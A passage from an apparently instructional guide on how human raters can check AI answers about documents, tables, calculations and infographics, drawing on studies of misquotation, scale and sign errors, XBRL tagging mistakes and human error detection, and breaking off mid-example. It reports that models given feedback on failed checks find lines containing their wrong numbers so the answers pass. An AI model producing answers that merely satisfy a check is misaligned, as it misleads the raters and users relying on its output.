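- Counting the words doesn't help, because both versions have 12. It would catch a dropped word.
- Reading the scan aloud one word at a time, while following the quotation with a finger, should catch it.
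- Typing the sentence from the scan and having a computer compare the two versions will catch it, unless the typist also writes "may".

A search often fails to reveal a dropped "not" because people search for distinctive words. If the page says "the auditors did not find a material weakness" and the answer leaves out "not", a search for "material weakness" leads to the right line and seems to confirm the quotation, so the rater still has to read the whole line.

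Raters also need to know how exact a quotation has to be. A model may correct a misspelling or modernise the punctuation in a quotation without changing its meaning. If the instructions don't cover this, one rater may accept the quotation and another may reject it.

Some misquotations contain no wrong words. Suppose the sentence in the contract continues after "written notice" with "unless the buyer has modified them". A quotation that stops at "notice" leaves out the exception. To catch this, the rater has to read the whole sentence on the page, and preferably the sentences on either side.

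A model can also join two passages inside one pair of quotation marks. A search for either half will find a match, so the rater should search for a phrase that spans the join, which won't appear in the document.

An AI answer can quote a document exactly but attribute the words to the wrong speaker or year. The minutes of a meeting may name the speaker once and then record their remarks for a page, and an annual report may reprint last year's statement beside this year's. The rater has to find the name or date that applies to the passage, even if it is on an earlier page. If a letter from 1998 quotes a report from 1995, the quoted words should be attributed to the report and dated 1995.

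## Right digits, wrong meaning: units, scale, signs, columns and footnotes

The meaning of a table cell depends on the text around it as well as its digits, so a rater who checks only the digits will accept answers that misread the labels, headings or notes.

### Where a cell gets its meaning

One cell in the invented table contains (412). To turn it into a statement about the company, a reader has to collect five more pieces of information:

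- the row label, "Operating income (loss)", names the item;
- the column heading gives the period, three months in 2025;
- the words in the top left corner give the scale and the currency, thousands of dollars;
- the brackets mark a loss;
- note 1 explains that the figure leaves out restructuring charges of 95.

Together they mean that the company made an operating loss of $412,000 in the three months to June 2025, before restructuring charges of $95,000.

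In a real report, the information needed to interpret a number can be far from it. A subheading that applies to a row may be 20 lines above it. When a table runs over several pages, the column headings may appear only on the first. The scale often has exceptions. Many American accounts are "in thousands, except per share data", so a loss per share of (0.12) in the same column is 12 cents, not 120 dollars. "Dollars" may be American, Canadian or Australian, and the report may specify which only on the accounting policies page. The units on chart axes cause similar problems.

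Brackets can also mean different things in different fields. *TEN* (Mehrotra, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a study of software that rebuilds damaged tables, reproduces a clinical table with the entry "13 (26)". The heading "n (%)" shows that the entry means 13 patients, or 26% of the group. An accountant might read "(26)" as minus 26.

### Four errors that a digit match misses

The table lists four false claims about the invented company. Each contains a number from the operating row, so a rater who searches for the digits will find them.

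| Error | False claim | What is true | What the rater has to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | It lost $412 million in the quarter | It lost $412 thousand | The words in the top left corner |
| Sign | It earned $412 thousand in the quarter | It lost that amount | The brackets and the row label |
| Column | It lost $731 thousand in the quarter | That is the six-month loss | The heading above the cell |
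| Footnote | It lost $412 thousand in the quarter after all charges | With restructuring, it lost $507 thousand | Note 1 |

**Scale.** The scale is given in the heading, so checking the cell alone won't show that "million" is wrong. A rater can sometimes notice the error from the size of the number. Here, a loss of $412 million would be 85 times the quarter's revenue of $4.82 million. But if the answer also gives revenue as $4,820 million, the two figures are in proportion, and the rater has to read the heading to find the error.

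**Sign.** A row label such as "Net income (loss)" can seem to fit either a profit or a loss, and the brackets around a negative number may be faint in a scan. Some reports print losses in red, which doesn't show in a black-and-white scan. Others rely on the label, so a plain 412 in a row called "Net loss" is a loss. In a row called "Decrease (increase) in receivables", brackets mean an increase. The rater therefore has to read the label and the brackets together. Dataset builders also get signs wrong, and one recorded gold answer about Amazon lacks its minus sign.

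**Column.** When a figure comes from the wrong column, the label, digits, scale and brackets can all be correct. The rater can't find the error by reading along the row, because it is visible only in the column heading, which may have scrolled off the screen. The rater has to check both the length of the period and the year in that heading. Models also mix up years. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that found the right two percentages in a company's reports, 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023, but swapped the years, so its answer showed a rise instead of a fall.

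**Footnote.** The amount, sign, scale and period are right, and only the words "after all charges" are wrong. A rater has to follow the marker in the row label to the note and then work out whether to add or subtract the charge. Charges increase a loss, so the loss including restructuring is 412 + 95 = 507. Subtracting would be correct for a profit, but here it would wrongly give 317. The note covers only the three months to June. If an answer gives the six-month loss including restructuring as $826 thousand (731 + 95), the rater can't confirm it from this table, because there may have been more charges between January and March.

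### Repeated labels, merged cells and restated figures

A row label is not always enough to identify a row. A table in *TEN* gives fuel costs for the energy company Ameren and its subsidiaries. Six of its rows are labeled "Coal", and their costs for 2007 range from $1.284 to $1.717 per million British thermal units. The subheadings above the rows show which part of the business each row covers. A rater who checks only "coal", "2007" and the price would accept a figure for the wrong subsidiary.

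Merged cells cause the same problem with columns. A report might print "Three months" once, centred over the columns for 2025 and 2024, and "Six months" once over the next two. The reader would then find only "2025" directly above both 412 and 731. Faint lines on a scan can make it hard to tell where one heading ends and the next begins. Software also gets this wrong. In the clinical table mentioned above, a disease name heads two columns of patients, but a language model turned it into an extra, empty column.

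Mehrotra and colleagues list other ways extraction moves numbers. Two neighbouring values can end up in one cell, as in "102, 205", or a comma can split "12,345" into "12" and "345". If the revenue figure of 4,820 were split this way, every later number in the row would move one column to the right, with all the digits still present. A rater who checks an answer against the extracted text can therefore accept a column error that they would see in the page image.

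Long labels often wrap onto a second line. Suppose a cash flow statement has these rows:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash paid for acquisitions, | |
| net of cash acquired | (310) |
| Purchase of equipment | (85) |

A reader who starts at "Cash paid for acquisitions" and reads straight across finds nothing, and may conclude that the value is missing or take a number from the row above. A tilted scan makes these mistakes even easier. It helps to start from a row whose number is certain, such as a total, and match labels to numbers from there. Where a cell really has no number, a dash usually means zero, but a blank may mean zero, not applicable or not reported.

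Restated figures are harder to check, because two documents can give different numbers for the same item and period without either containing a misprint. Companies revise earlier figures when they correct an error or change an accounting method. Suppose the invented company's 2024 report gave three-month revenue as 4,610, and the company later corrected this to the 4,580 in the 2025 table. A claim that revenue in that quarter was $4.61 million agrees with the 2024 report and contradicts the 2025 table. The increase to 2025 is 240 with the corrected figure and 210 with the original. To judge such claims, a rater has to know which document the question is about and look for words such as "restated" or "as previously reported". The restated figure is normally the right one to compare with 2025, because both figures are on the same basis.

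### Wrong answers that pass an automatic check

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) measured how often wrong answers pass a check based on matching text. Its benchmark, Filing-Evidence, has 1,000 questions about 90 annual and quarterly reports that 45 large American companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Each question names a company, an item and a period. A model receives the text of three pages in random order: the page with the answer, a neighbouring page and a random one. It has to return a value, its scale, the page and a quotation containing the number, or reply that the figure isn't there, which is the correct reply for 125 questions.

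Software then makes four checks:

1. The answer is in the required format.
2. The cited page is one of the three that the model received.
3. The quotation appears on that page word for word.
4. The value appears in the quotation.

The four checks don't use the correct answer, so a model could claim that the invented company lost $412 million, quote the operating row as evidence, and pass them all. The same row would also support a claim of a quarterly loss of 731.

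Nandula tested ten models from ten developers, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Their accuracy on the 875 answerable questions, counting only answers whose evidence passed the checks, ranged from 17.1% to 82.7%. Together, the models gave 5,293 correct answers and 944 wrong values that passed all four checks, so about 15% of the passing answers to these questions were wrong. The share was about 5% for the most accurate model, Qwen3.5-9B, and about 32% for the least accurate, OLMo-3-7B. In another 73 cases, a model gave a figure that passed the checks for an item that was not on the pages.

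The 944 errors divide as follows:

| Error | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Right digits, wrong scale or unit | 57% | 540 |
| Another period or column from the right line | 30% | 280 |
| Wrong item | 13% | 120 |

In 87% of the errors that passed the checks, the model had found the right line but misread what the number meant. The checks had already removed many other errors, such as numbers that did not appear in the quotation.

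One of Nandula's examples is a question about Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the nine months to September 2025. Qwen3.5-9B quoted the line "Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145" and answered −2,874 million. The answer key gives 3,145. The quoted line has four figures and no column headings. Someone who assumed the same column order as in the invented table would also have chosen −2,874. Only the column headings can show whether the filing orders its columns differently or the key, which comes from the company's machine-readable tags, is wrong.

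For 30 of the answerable questions, the page with the figure doesn't state the scale, so a rater who opened only the cited page couldn't confirm it. These questions account for little of the overall result. Without them, scale and unit errors still make up 54% of the wrong answers that passed.

Nandula also tried telling a model which check it had failed and letting it answer once more. Only answers that had failed got a second attempt, so retrying could not remove wrong answers that had already passed, but it did add new ones. Across the ten models, it produced 204 more correct answers and 79 more wrong answers that passed. About 28% of the answers to answerable questions that passed only on the second attempt were wrong, nearly twice the share on the first attempt. A model can satisfy the check by finding a line that contains its wrong number. The same could happen if a rater sent an answer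 back with the comment "this number isn't in your quotation".

Longer reasoning helped more. Five of the ten models have a mode in which they work through a problem before answering, and all five gave fewer wrong answers that passed when they used it. For gpt-oss-20b, the number fell from 112 to 56. However, the models generated 8 to 67 times as much text in this mode, and Qwen3.5-9B became less accurate overall, mainly because it often reached the length limit before it finished.

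The study is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and an AI assistant did the quality control. The assistant approved 98 of 100 questions in the final round, but Nandula did not independently verify the full sample. A planned manual review of the error categories was not done, so the split in the table depends on fixed rules in the software. Models had to state the scale in a separate field, and they might make fewer or more scale errors in ordinary sentences. Larger models may also do better.

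The study did not cover two of the four errors in the invented example. Nandula did not grade signs, because companies print negative values inconsistently, so "earned $412 thousand" would count as correct. Each answer was also a single value, with no room for a qualifying footnote. The models read text instead of scans. No human raters took part, so the results show which errors a text match misses, but not how many a person would catch.

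### Mistakes in companies' own filings

People make similar errors with figures from their own company. American companies have to tag their accounts in a machine-readable format called XBRL. Each figure's tag identifies the item, period and unit, and stores the value with its sign, written out in full. The person preparing the tags has to record what each printed number means, which is close to what a rater does when interpreting a cell.

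About 10% of filings contained a scale error, according to FEI Daily's *3 Biggest XBRL Mistakes of the First Quarter*, and the rate had barely fallen over time. A typical error is entering 302,456 instead of 302,456,000, most likely because the paper version prints the shorter figure. In one or two filings each period, every value had the wrong scale. *Calcbench Analysis Shows SEC XBRL Filing Errors* gives a similar range, 8% to 12% of filings.

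Regulators have found much larger errors in individual figures. The SEC's *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019) describes a company that reported $800 million in shares held by outside investors but tagged the value as $8 billion. An error of a factor of ten can't have come from confusing thousands with millions. XBRL US (2025) reproduces a later SEC notice about a company that tagged $78 million as $78.

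When a figure appears twice, a rater can easily catch some of these errors by comparing the two versions. The SEC's *Scaling Errors Between Entity Common Stock Shares Outstanding and Common Stock Shares* (2020) says the share counts on a report's cover and balance sheet should not normally differ by more than a hundredfold. A rater needs a tighter limit, because a hundredfold test would miss the tenfold error above.

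Sign errors seem even more common. The Calcbench analysis found them in about half of filings. *Staff Observations From Review of Interactive Data Financial Statements* (2010), an SEC staff review of filings from that summer, reported that some companies had entered negative values just to make brackets appear on screen. *Staff Technical Observations on Review of XBRL Financial Statements*, Posner's summary of SEC staff observations, names wrong negative values as the most common error.

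The errors occur because tags and printed pages follow different sign conventions. Ramanan's *ESEF Errors and Common Pitfalls* (2021) explains that in European filings, a tag's definition determines the sign of its value, while the sign on the printed page usually depends on whether the item adds to or reduces the total. A company may print dividends paid in brackets because the money is going out, but the tag already means "paid", so the tagged value should be positive. XBRL International's *More SEC insights on tagging errors* gives accumulated depreciation as another example. A rater doesn't have to translate between two systems, so the rate of 50% is probably far too high for rating work. But the mistake starts the same way, with someone reading the brackets without considering what the label means.

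Dates and periods go wrong less often. The Calcbench analysis found errors in the fiscal period, year or balance sheet date in about 3% of filings, but that covers only the details that describe the whole report, not the period of each figure. In the SEC notice that XBRL US reproduces, some companies had calculated the value of their outside shareholdings at mid-year but tagged it with the year-end date.

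Missing values are often numbers inside row labels. A balance sheet may have a row called "Accounts receivable, net of allowance of 120 and 95", where the two numbers are each year's allowance for bad debts. SEC staff found that some companies left such amounts untagged or tagged them incorrectly. A rater who looks only in the columns could also miss them and wrongly accept a claim that the report gives no figure for the allowance.

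Choosing the wrong item is the hardest error to see from the tags alone. Journal of Accountancy notes that an accountant has to choose from more than 50 tags for interest income and more than 20 for cash. Users may not be able to spot a wrong choice unless they compare the tags in detail with the original statements and notes. Some companies repeated their errors because they used their first filing as a template for later ones.

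All these percentages are shares of filings with at least one error, not shares of figures. A filing can contain thousands of tagged figures. If each filing had 1,000 and errors fell independently, a scale error in 10% of filings would mean about one wrong figure in 10,000. In practice errors cluster, as in the filings where every value had the wrong scale. The group that writes checking rules for XBRL found at least one error in 34% of recent filings, and XBRL International's *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble* describes many of these errors as minor.

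The rates have probably fallen since these counts. CFA Institute's *SEC Filers’ Errors in XBRL Format Dropped 64%* (2016) credits the group's first automatic rules, which check for problems such as wrong negative values and dates, with a 64% drop in errors in the data they cover. But the SEC's *Office of Structured Disclosure Staff Observations, Guidance, and Trends* includes reminders about negative values from 2016 and 2017 and about scaling from 2016 and 2019, and Cooley's *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks* still lists sign errors.

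### What people find hard to verify

*TEN* includes a user study that comes closer to a rater's task. Mehrotra and colleagues gave 21 spreadsheet users original tables from financial documents and copies rebuilt by software. The software worked from flattened text, like the text you get from OCR or from copying a PDF, not directly from images. Participants compared each copy with the original, corrected it, and rated how easy it was to verify, from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy). The study used 20 tables, each in two rebuilt versions, and three people worked on each table.

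The table below compares ratings from cases where a participant had to make a certain kind of correction in one version but not the other.

| What needed correcting | Ease of verifying, with the fault | Without the fault | Pairs | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete values | 4.52 | 5.52 | 25 | Yes |
| Cells in the wrong position | 4.69 | 5.56 | 16 | Yes |
| Row headings | 4.29 | 5.57 | 21 | Yes |
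| Data cells | 4.28 | 5.44 | 18 | Yes |
| Missing values | 5.11 | 5.51 | 35 | No |
| Column headings | 5.38 | 5.10 | 21 | No |
| Notes, such as "values in thousands" | 5.44 | 5.44 | 9 | No |

Faults inside the body of a table made verification harder. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that these faults are hard to locate because other data surrounds them. The evidence is modest. They ran nine comparisons of this kind, two of them not in the table. Four gave significant results, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

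The identical ratings for notes don't show that people notice faulty notes easily. There were only nine pairs, and someone who never looks at the scale will find a table with a faulty scale note just as easy to verify as a correct one. The same problem affects every rating in the study, because a table can seem easy to check even when the reader misses its errors. People rated one version of the software clearly more accurate than the other (4.97 against 4.30 on a seven-point scale), but the difference in how easy their tables were to verify was small and not significant (5.45 against 5.30).

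The study can't show how often people catch errors, because the person running a session gave a hint whenever a participant missed a serious one. Participants also had no stake in the result and weren't familiar with the data.

In *Fin-RATE*, Jiang and colleagues had experts answer 2,500 questions about changes in a company's filings over several years. The experts got 85.9% fully right, gave incomplete answers to 313 and wrong answers to 40. The published results do not show how many of those mistakes involved a wrong year, scale or sign, and the experts were answering questions rather than checking answers.

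No study appears to have measured how often people catch a wrong scale, sign or column, or a missing footnote, when they check an answer against a table. Researchers could measure this by planting such errors in model answers, as Barchard and colleagues did with typing errors.

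## Claims that need arithmetic over table cells

The figure in the claim "three-month revenue grew by 5.2%" doesn't appear in the invented table, so the rater can't search for it and has to calculate it. The model may have chosen the wrong cells, used the wrong formula, or miscalculated. A calculator only helps the rater catch a miscalculation.

### Cells, formula and calculation

The calculations are short once the rater has determined the scale and signs of the inputs. Here are four from the invented table, in thousands of dollars.

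| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth, three months | (4,820 − 4,580) ÷ 4,580 | 5.2% |
| Revenue growth, six months | (9,310 − 9,075) ÷ 9,075 | 2.6% |
| Operating margin, three months 2024 | 156 ÷ 4,580 | 3.4% |
| Operating margin, three months 2025 | −412 ÷ 4,820 | −8.5% |

An answer that says quarterly revenue grew by 2.6% can have correct arithmetic and still be wrong if the model took its numbers from the wrong table cells. A rater who redoes the division with those cells will confirm the claim. To find the error, the rater has to choose the cells from the question first, then compare them with the model's.

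A wrong formula can be hard to notice because its result is often close to the right one. Growth is the change divided by the earlier figure, so a rise from 4,580 to 4,820 is 240 ÷ 4,580 = 5.2%. Dividing by the later figure gives 240 ÷ 4,820 = 5.0%, which is easy to mistake for 5.2% rounded.

A ratio can also be wrong because its two numbers come from different periods. Dividing the three-month loss by six-month revenue gives −4.4%, which is not the margin for either period. *MFMDQwen* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real claim of this type, which its model for detecting financial misinformation wrongly accepted. The claim gave the toolmaker Kennametal's six-month operating margin as 7.4%. The table behind it covered several periods, so checking the claim meant picking out the six-month sales and operating income.

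Sometimes the rater has to work out which cells to use. The invented table has no column for January to March, but the rater can subtract revenue for the three months to June from revenue for the six months to June. That gives 4,490 in 2025 and 4,495 in 2024, so a claim that revenue fell slightly in the first quarter is true.

### Percentage points and changes through zero

The operating margin fell from 3.4% to −8.5%, a drop of about 12 percentage points. A model might wrongly call this a 12% fall, which would only take the margin from 3.4% to 3.0%.

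The unrounded margins are about 3.406% and −8.548%, which are 11.954 points apart, or 12.0 to one decimal place. A rater who subtracts the rounded margins gets 11.9 points and may reject the correct figure. Rounding only at the end is safer.

Percentage change becomes misleading when a value crosses zero. Operating income went from a profit of 156 to a loss of 412, and the usual formula gives −568 ÷ 156, a fall of 364%. If the years were reversed, the formula would give 568 ÷ −412, or −138%, and the recovery would look like a fall. Dividing by the absolute value of the first figure corrects the direction, but the result still depends heavily on how close that figure is to zero. If the earlier profit had been 1 instead of 156, the fall would be 41,300%.

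A percentage change from a starting value of zero is undefined. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007) measured how much errors had changed the results of working spreadsheets, and they encountered this problem with four errors in cells that had started at zero. They also caution that percentage changes in percentages mean less than percentage changes in dollar amounts.

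An answer that reports a swing from a profit of $156,000 to a loss of $412,000 avoids a potentially misleading percentage. If it reports a 364% fall instead, the rater can confirm the arithmetic but should be free to mark the wording as misleading.

### Rounding

Suppose the report gave revenue in millions, as 4.8 for 2025 and 4.6 for 2024. Dividing these gives growth of 4.3%, although the figures in thousands give 5.2%. The two results are compatible. A printed 4.8 can stand for anything from 4.75 to 4.85, and a printed 4.6 for anything from 4.55 to 4.65, so:

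- the lowest possible growth is 4.75 ÷ 4.65 − 1, or about 2.2%;
- the highest possible growth is 4.85 ÷ 4.55 − 1, or about 6.6%.

The range is wide because the change in revenue is small compared with the rounding. With the figures in thousands, growth must lie between 5.22% and 5.26%.

Every value in the wider range is positive, so revenue certainly rose. A claim of 8% growth is false. A claim of 6.5% is possible, but the two figures don't support it any more than they support 3%. If the report's text says that revenue grew by 5.2%, an answer that repeats this is right even though the rater calculates 4.3%, because the company presumably used unrounded figures.

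This suggests a rule for raters:

1. Recompute the figure from the most detailed numbers in the document, and round it to as many decimals as the claim has. If the two match, accept the claim.
2. If they don't match, work out the range that the printed numbers allow. If the claim is outside it, reject the claim.
3. If the claim is inside the range, look for the figure elsewhere in the document. If it isn't there, the document neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

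### How much tolerance to allow

Liu and colleagues show why raters need such a rule with an example from FinDVer, a dataset of claims about financial reports, each labelled as supported or refuted. One claim says a company's working capital deficit rose by "approximately 38.33%" between March and December 2023. The report gives the deficit as $84,255 in March and $116,603 in December. The claim is labelled "refuted", and Liu and colleagues say their model made an arithmetic error by accepting it.

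The correct rise is 32,348 ÷ 84,255, or 38.39%. The claim is off by 0.06 percentage points, which amounts to about $53 in the final deficit. Rounding in the two printed figures can't explain the difference, since it could only put the rise between 38.392% and 38.394%. Liu and colleagues give neither the recomputed percentage nor a tolerance, so it isn't clear whether the label is based on this difference or on something else in the report.

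The rule above would reject the claim, and that seems the better default. Writing two decimals implies that both are known, but the second is wrong, and a wrong decimal can be a sign of a wrong input. There is also a case for accepting the claim, because "approximately" tells the reader not to rely on the last digit, and both figures round to 38%. If the instructions say that "approximately" allows rounding to a whole percentage, the rater should accept it.

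A looser tolerance would settle this case but cause worse mistakes. The 5% tolerance commonly used to score answers about charts would accept anything from 36.5% to 40.3%. It would also accept 4,580, the previous year's figure, as the invented company's three-month revenue in 2025, because it is 4.98% below the correct figure.

A verdict of "refuted" doesn't distinguish an error of $53 from one of $50,000. If the rater also records the recomputed value, someone can apply a different tolerance later without repeating the work.

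### How accurate people are

People with financial training do these calculations much more accurately than people without it. For *FinQA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) had finance professionals write 8,281 questions about company earnings reports, each with the steps needed to answer it. Two other professionals then answered a sample of 200 questions and got 92.25% and 90.06% right. Crowdworkers, who received the same $2 per question, averaged 50.68%. Two crowdworkers given the same question agreed only about 60% of the time.

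About 59% of the questions needed only one operation and 33% needed two. Division was the most common operation. Chen and colleagues had removed tables with more than 20 rows or complicated headings, so the remaining tables were simpler than many in real reports.

Most of the crowdworkers' wrong answers probably came from choosing the wrong cells or the wrong formula rather than from slips in arithmetic. Participants also wrote down their steps, and 48.17% of the crowdworkers' sets of steps matched the recorded ones, close to their 50.68% for answers. For the professionals, the figures were 87.49% for steps and 91.16% for answers.

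*ConvFinQA* (2022), a related dataset in which questions can build on earlier ones, reports almost the same accuracy for experts, 89.44%. Laypeople did worse than the models of the time. In *FinMR* (2025), two senior finance instructors scored 91% and 86% on questions that combine text and images, although only a third of that dataset is mathematical. Even specialists got about one answer in ten wrong, though some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the gold answers.

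Non-specialists can look up some of the knowledge they lack. *FinanceMath* (2023) gave 50 finance problems to two people with a professional qualification in investment analysis and two without. Working from memory, the experts averaged 73% and the non-experts 58%. Everyone then used the internet and textbooks to correct their mistakes, and the averages rose to 92% and 84%. With reference material, the non-experts did better than the experts had done from memory. This comparison favors the non-experts, because it was their second attempt and they may have known which answers needed correcting. Still, adding definitions of margin, growth and similar terms to a rater's instructions would take little effort.

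Crowdworkers do much better when the task is mostly looking things up. Hwang, Yim and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Exploration on WikiSQL with Table-Aware Word Contextualization*, asked 246 crowdworkers 1,551 questions about Wikipedia tables. The workers had to copy a value, compute one, or say that the table didn't contain the answer. They got 88.3% right after Hwang and colleagues corrected errors in the gold answers.

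Some workers picked the wrong column. Another typical mistake was to apply only one of several conditions joined by "and", perhaps because people often use "and" loosely to mean "or". For example, a question might ask how many of the invented table's four columns show revenue above 4,600 and an operating loss. The answer is two, but someone who checks only the revenue gets three.

A rater who recomputes a claim does the same work as these people, so their error rates are a reasonable first guess for how often the rater will recompute it wrongly. Reading through the model's calculation instead is more like inspecting a spreadsheet.

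### Finding errors in someone else's calculation

People are much better at doing calculations than at finding errors in finished ones. According to *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), they are 95% to 99% accurate when they calculate or fill in spreadsheet cells. But in nine experiments with over 1,000 participants in total, people who inspected spreadsheets found only 60% of the errors on average.

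*Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that people working alone find 50% to 60% of the errors planted in spreadsheets, even when they are looking for errors and go through every formula. Results are similar in software inspection, where individuals find 40% to 60% of the errors in a program and groups find 70% to 80%. Individuals find fewer when they rush or when the inspection goes on too long.

*Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that people find nearly 90% of errors only when the errors are typing mistakes or references to the wrong cell, and only in short formulas. They find a much smaller share of logic errors, errors in long formulas, and omissions, where something is missing from the calculation.

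The types of error that are hard to find are also common. In a spreadsheet experiment by Panko and Halverson, 45% of participants' errors were errors of logic, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical slips. In a study by Panko and Sprague that used a different task, 53% were omissions and only 3% were mechanical slips. A rater who reads "412 + 731 = 1,143" as the company's total loss for the year so far can check the addition at a glance. The mistake is in the logic, because the six-month loss of 731 already includes the 412.

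Most of the detection rates come from errors that experimenters planted, and these may be easier or harder to see than natural ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) argues that planted errors are a fair test only if their types, frequencies and visibility match real ones, which earlier experiments hadn't ensured. Its own test used 44 spreadsheets containing 97 errors that people had made while solving a problem, and gave each spreadsheet to a different person to inspect. Planting errors in model answers to test raters carries the same risk, so errors that models have actually made would be a better test.

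Inspectors also flag things that turn out to be fine. Powell and colleagues had two researchers independently audit each of 25 spreadsheets in use at five organisations, using auditing software. The researchers raised 381 issues, but only 117 counted as errors after interviews with the people who had built the spreadsheets. The rest were poor practice or not a problem. A rater usually can't ask the model's developer or the company what a calculation was meant to do, so some suspicious steps will stay unresolved.

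### What a displayed calculation adds

A system can show its calculation in several ways. For the claim that three-month revenue rose by $240,000, it could highlight the cells containing 4,820 and 4,580. It could list the steps in words: take the revenue row, take the two three-month figures, and subtract the earlier from the later. Or it could show the query, an instruction in a database language such as SQL that a computer runs to get the result.

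Highlights show which cells the model used but not what it did with them. The same two cells would be highlighted whether the answer was a rise of 240, the correct growth rate of 5.2% or the incorrect one of 5.0%. Berant, Deutch and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts*, give an example in which "more than 4" and "at least 5 and also less than 17" highlight the same cells in a table of football players. They therefore combined the highlights with a sentence describing the query.

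One system turned each question into up to seven candidate queries, and 35 crowdworkers had to choose the correct one or say that none was correct. Each worker had 20 questions about Wikipedia tables, and the workers chose correctly 78.4% of the time. Workers who saw only the formal queries could not pick out the correct ones.

A correct query was among the candidates in 392 of the 700 cases, and workers chose a correct one in 312 of those. Together with the overall success rate, this implies that workers accepted a wrong query in roughly 70 of the other 308 cases, or nearly one in four, even though every candidate was wrong and the explanations were clear.

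Berant and colleagues also tested what the highlights added by showing ten workers both highlights and sentences, and another ten only sentences. The highlights cut the average time for 20 questions from 24.7 to 16.2 minutes, but both groups were equally accurate.

*Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (Eyal, Bachar and colleagues, 2023) compares SQL with a query plan, which breaks a query into simple steps that each produce a table. Four software engineers who were not SQL experts judged whether about 20 difficult queries matched the questions they were meant to answer. Half of the queries were wrong.

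| | Query plan | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Right about correct queries | 79% | 25% |
| Right about incorrect queries | 53% | 50% |
| Right overall | 67% | 34% |
| Average time per query | 123 seconds | 132 seconds |

Almost all of the large overall difference comes from the correct queries. With SQL, the engineers rejected three-quarters of these, which is why they did worse than chance, whereas with the plan they accepted most of them. The plan hardly improved their ability to catch incorrect queries, and 53% is close to chance. The study is also very small, and the overall difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.06).

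Plans in plain language may be easier to follow. Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering*, built a system that writes a plan in words, turns each step into a small SQL query, and highlights the cells that each step used. They showed 32 computer science students tables, statements about them, and explanations of how a system had judged each statement. The students then predicted whether the system had called the statement true or false. They were right 93.00% of the time with the plans, 83.68% with a single SQL query, and 84.29% and 86.50% with two other kinds of step-by-step explanation.

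Predicting an answer is different from checking it. If a plan states that it uses the six-month columns for a question about the quarter, a student can follow it to the same wrong answer and score a point for predicting it. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether explanations help judges tell if an answer is right, but the only judges were language models. On the same set of statements, three OpenAI models were right 72% to 77% of the time with the plans and 50% to 56% with SQL. Nobody has shown that people would improve as much.

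A displayed calculation is also useful to a rater only if it produced the answer. When one of the system's queries fails to run, the system uses a language model's direct answer instead. This happened for 3.16% of the statements in one dataset and 13.58% of the questions in another. In those cases, the displayed steps would not show how the system reached its answer.

### A valid calculation for the wrong question

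A rater checking a displayed calculation has to decide both whether it is valid and whether it answers the question. It is valid if its numbers are in the table, each step follows from the last, and the arithmetic is right. Software can check much of this by rerunning the calculation, but if the question is about quarterly growth and the formula uses the six-month columns, the rerun will still give the same wrong answer of 2.6%.

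An incorrect method can still produce the right answer. Berant and colleagues give the example of a question about the last year a football team played in the USL A-League. A correct query finds the latest year listed with that league, which is 2004. An incorrect query finds the earliest year in which the team had its best result in a cup competition, which is also 2004. For this reason, Chen and colleagues score the steps as well as the answer, and warn that scoring the answer alone overestimates how well a model does. Scoring the steps can underestimate it, because a valid method may be penalised for differing from the recorded one.

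Such coincidences are common in real work. Of the 117 errors that Powell and colleagues confirmed, 47 had no effect on the results, often because the wrong cell and the right one held the same value. Some of the people who built the spreadsheets already knew that a formula wasn't quite right but kept it because it gave the right answer. These errors can make the results wrong later if someone changes one of the cells.

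If a rater judges only the final claim, a correct number is still a true claim even when the calculation behind it is faulty. If the answer includes the calculation, each step is also a claim, and the rater should mark any faulty step. When the form has only a single box for "correct", raters have to guess whether the developer wants them to judge the steps or only the final number.

Models and people may also overlook the same condition. Nguyen and colleagues report that most of their system's errors arise in the plan, which often leaves out a condition or puts steps in the wrong order. Crowdworkers in the WikiSQL test also typically left out a condition when they made mistakes. In the example about revenue above 4,600 and an operating loss, a model that ignores the loss answers three, and a rater who also ignores it will agree.

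To guard against this, the rater can mark each requirement in the question (the item, the period, the comparison and every condition) before looking at the calculation. The instructors in *FinMR* similarly circled the critical information in each question as they worked. The rater can then look for the step that deals with each requirement, and in this example would find that no step mentions the loss.

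## Infographics: many panels, unlabelled values and counts

An infographic combines short text, charts, maps and icons. A rater checks one in the same five steps as a table, but the evidence is harder to find and interpret. An infographic may have six small charts on one tall image, with no fixed reading order, unlike the lines of a text or the rows and columns of a table. The designer may also leave the values off the bars, use icons to stand for quantities, and put the base of a percentage (the group it is a percentage of) in another panel or in small print at the bottom.

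In *ChartGalaxy++*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used software to break 217,195 infographic charts into their parts. The average chart had 72 pieces of text, pictures and shapes, arranged in about 15 groups.

Decoration can also mislead. If a designer draws a human figure for 100 people and another twice as tall for 200, with the same proportions, the larger figure is also twice as wide. It therefore covers four times the area, which makes the difference look much bigger than it is.

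OCR is less useful on infographics than on ordinary documents. *ICDAR 2021 Competition on Document Visual Question Answering* (2021) reports that most leading systems in an earlier document contest relied only on OCR text. They did worse on questions that depended on graphics, handwriting or layout, so the organisers added an infographic task with fewer purely textual questions.

### Four checks on one image

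Suppose a company publishes an infographic about its staff, with these invented panels:

| Panel | Contents |
|---|---|
| Headline | "2,400 employees in three offices" |
| Bar chart | Employees in each office, with gridlines every 200 and no values on the bars |
| Icons | Seven and a half bicycles, for employees who cycle to work; a key shows that one bicycle stands for 20 people |
| First ring | "35% work from home at least one day a week" |
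| Second ring | "60% of them are women" |
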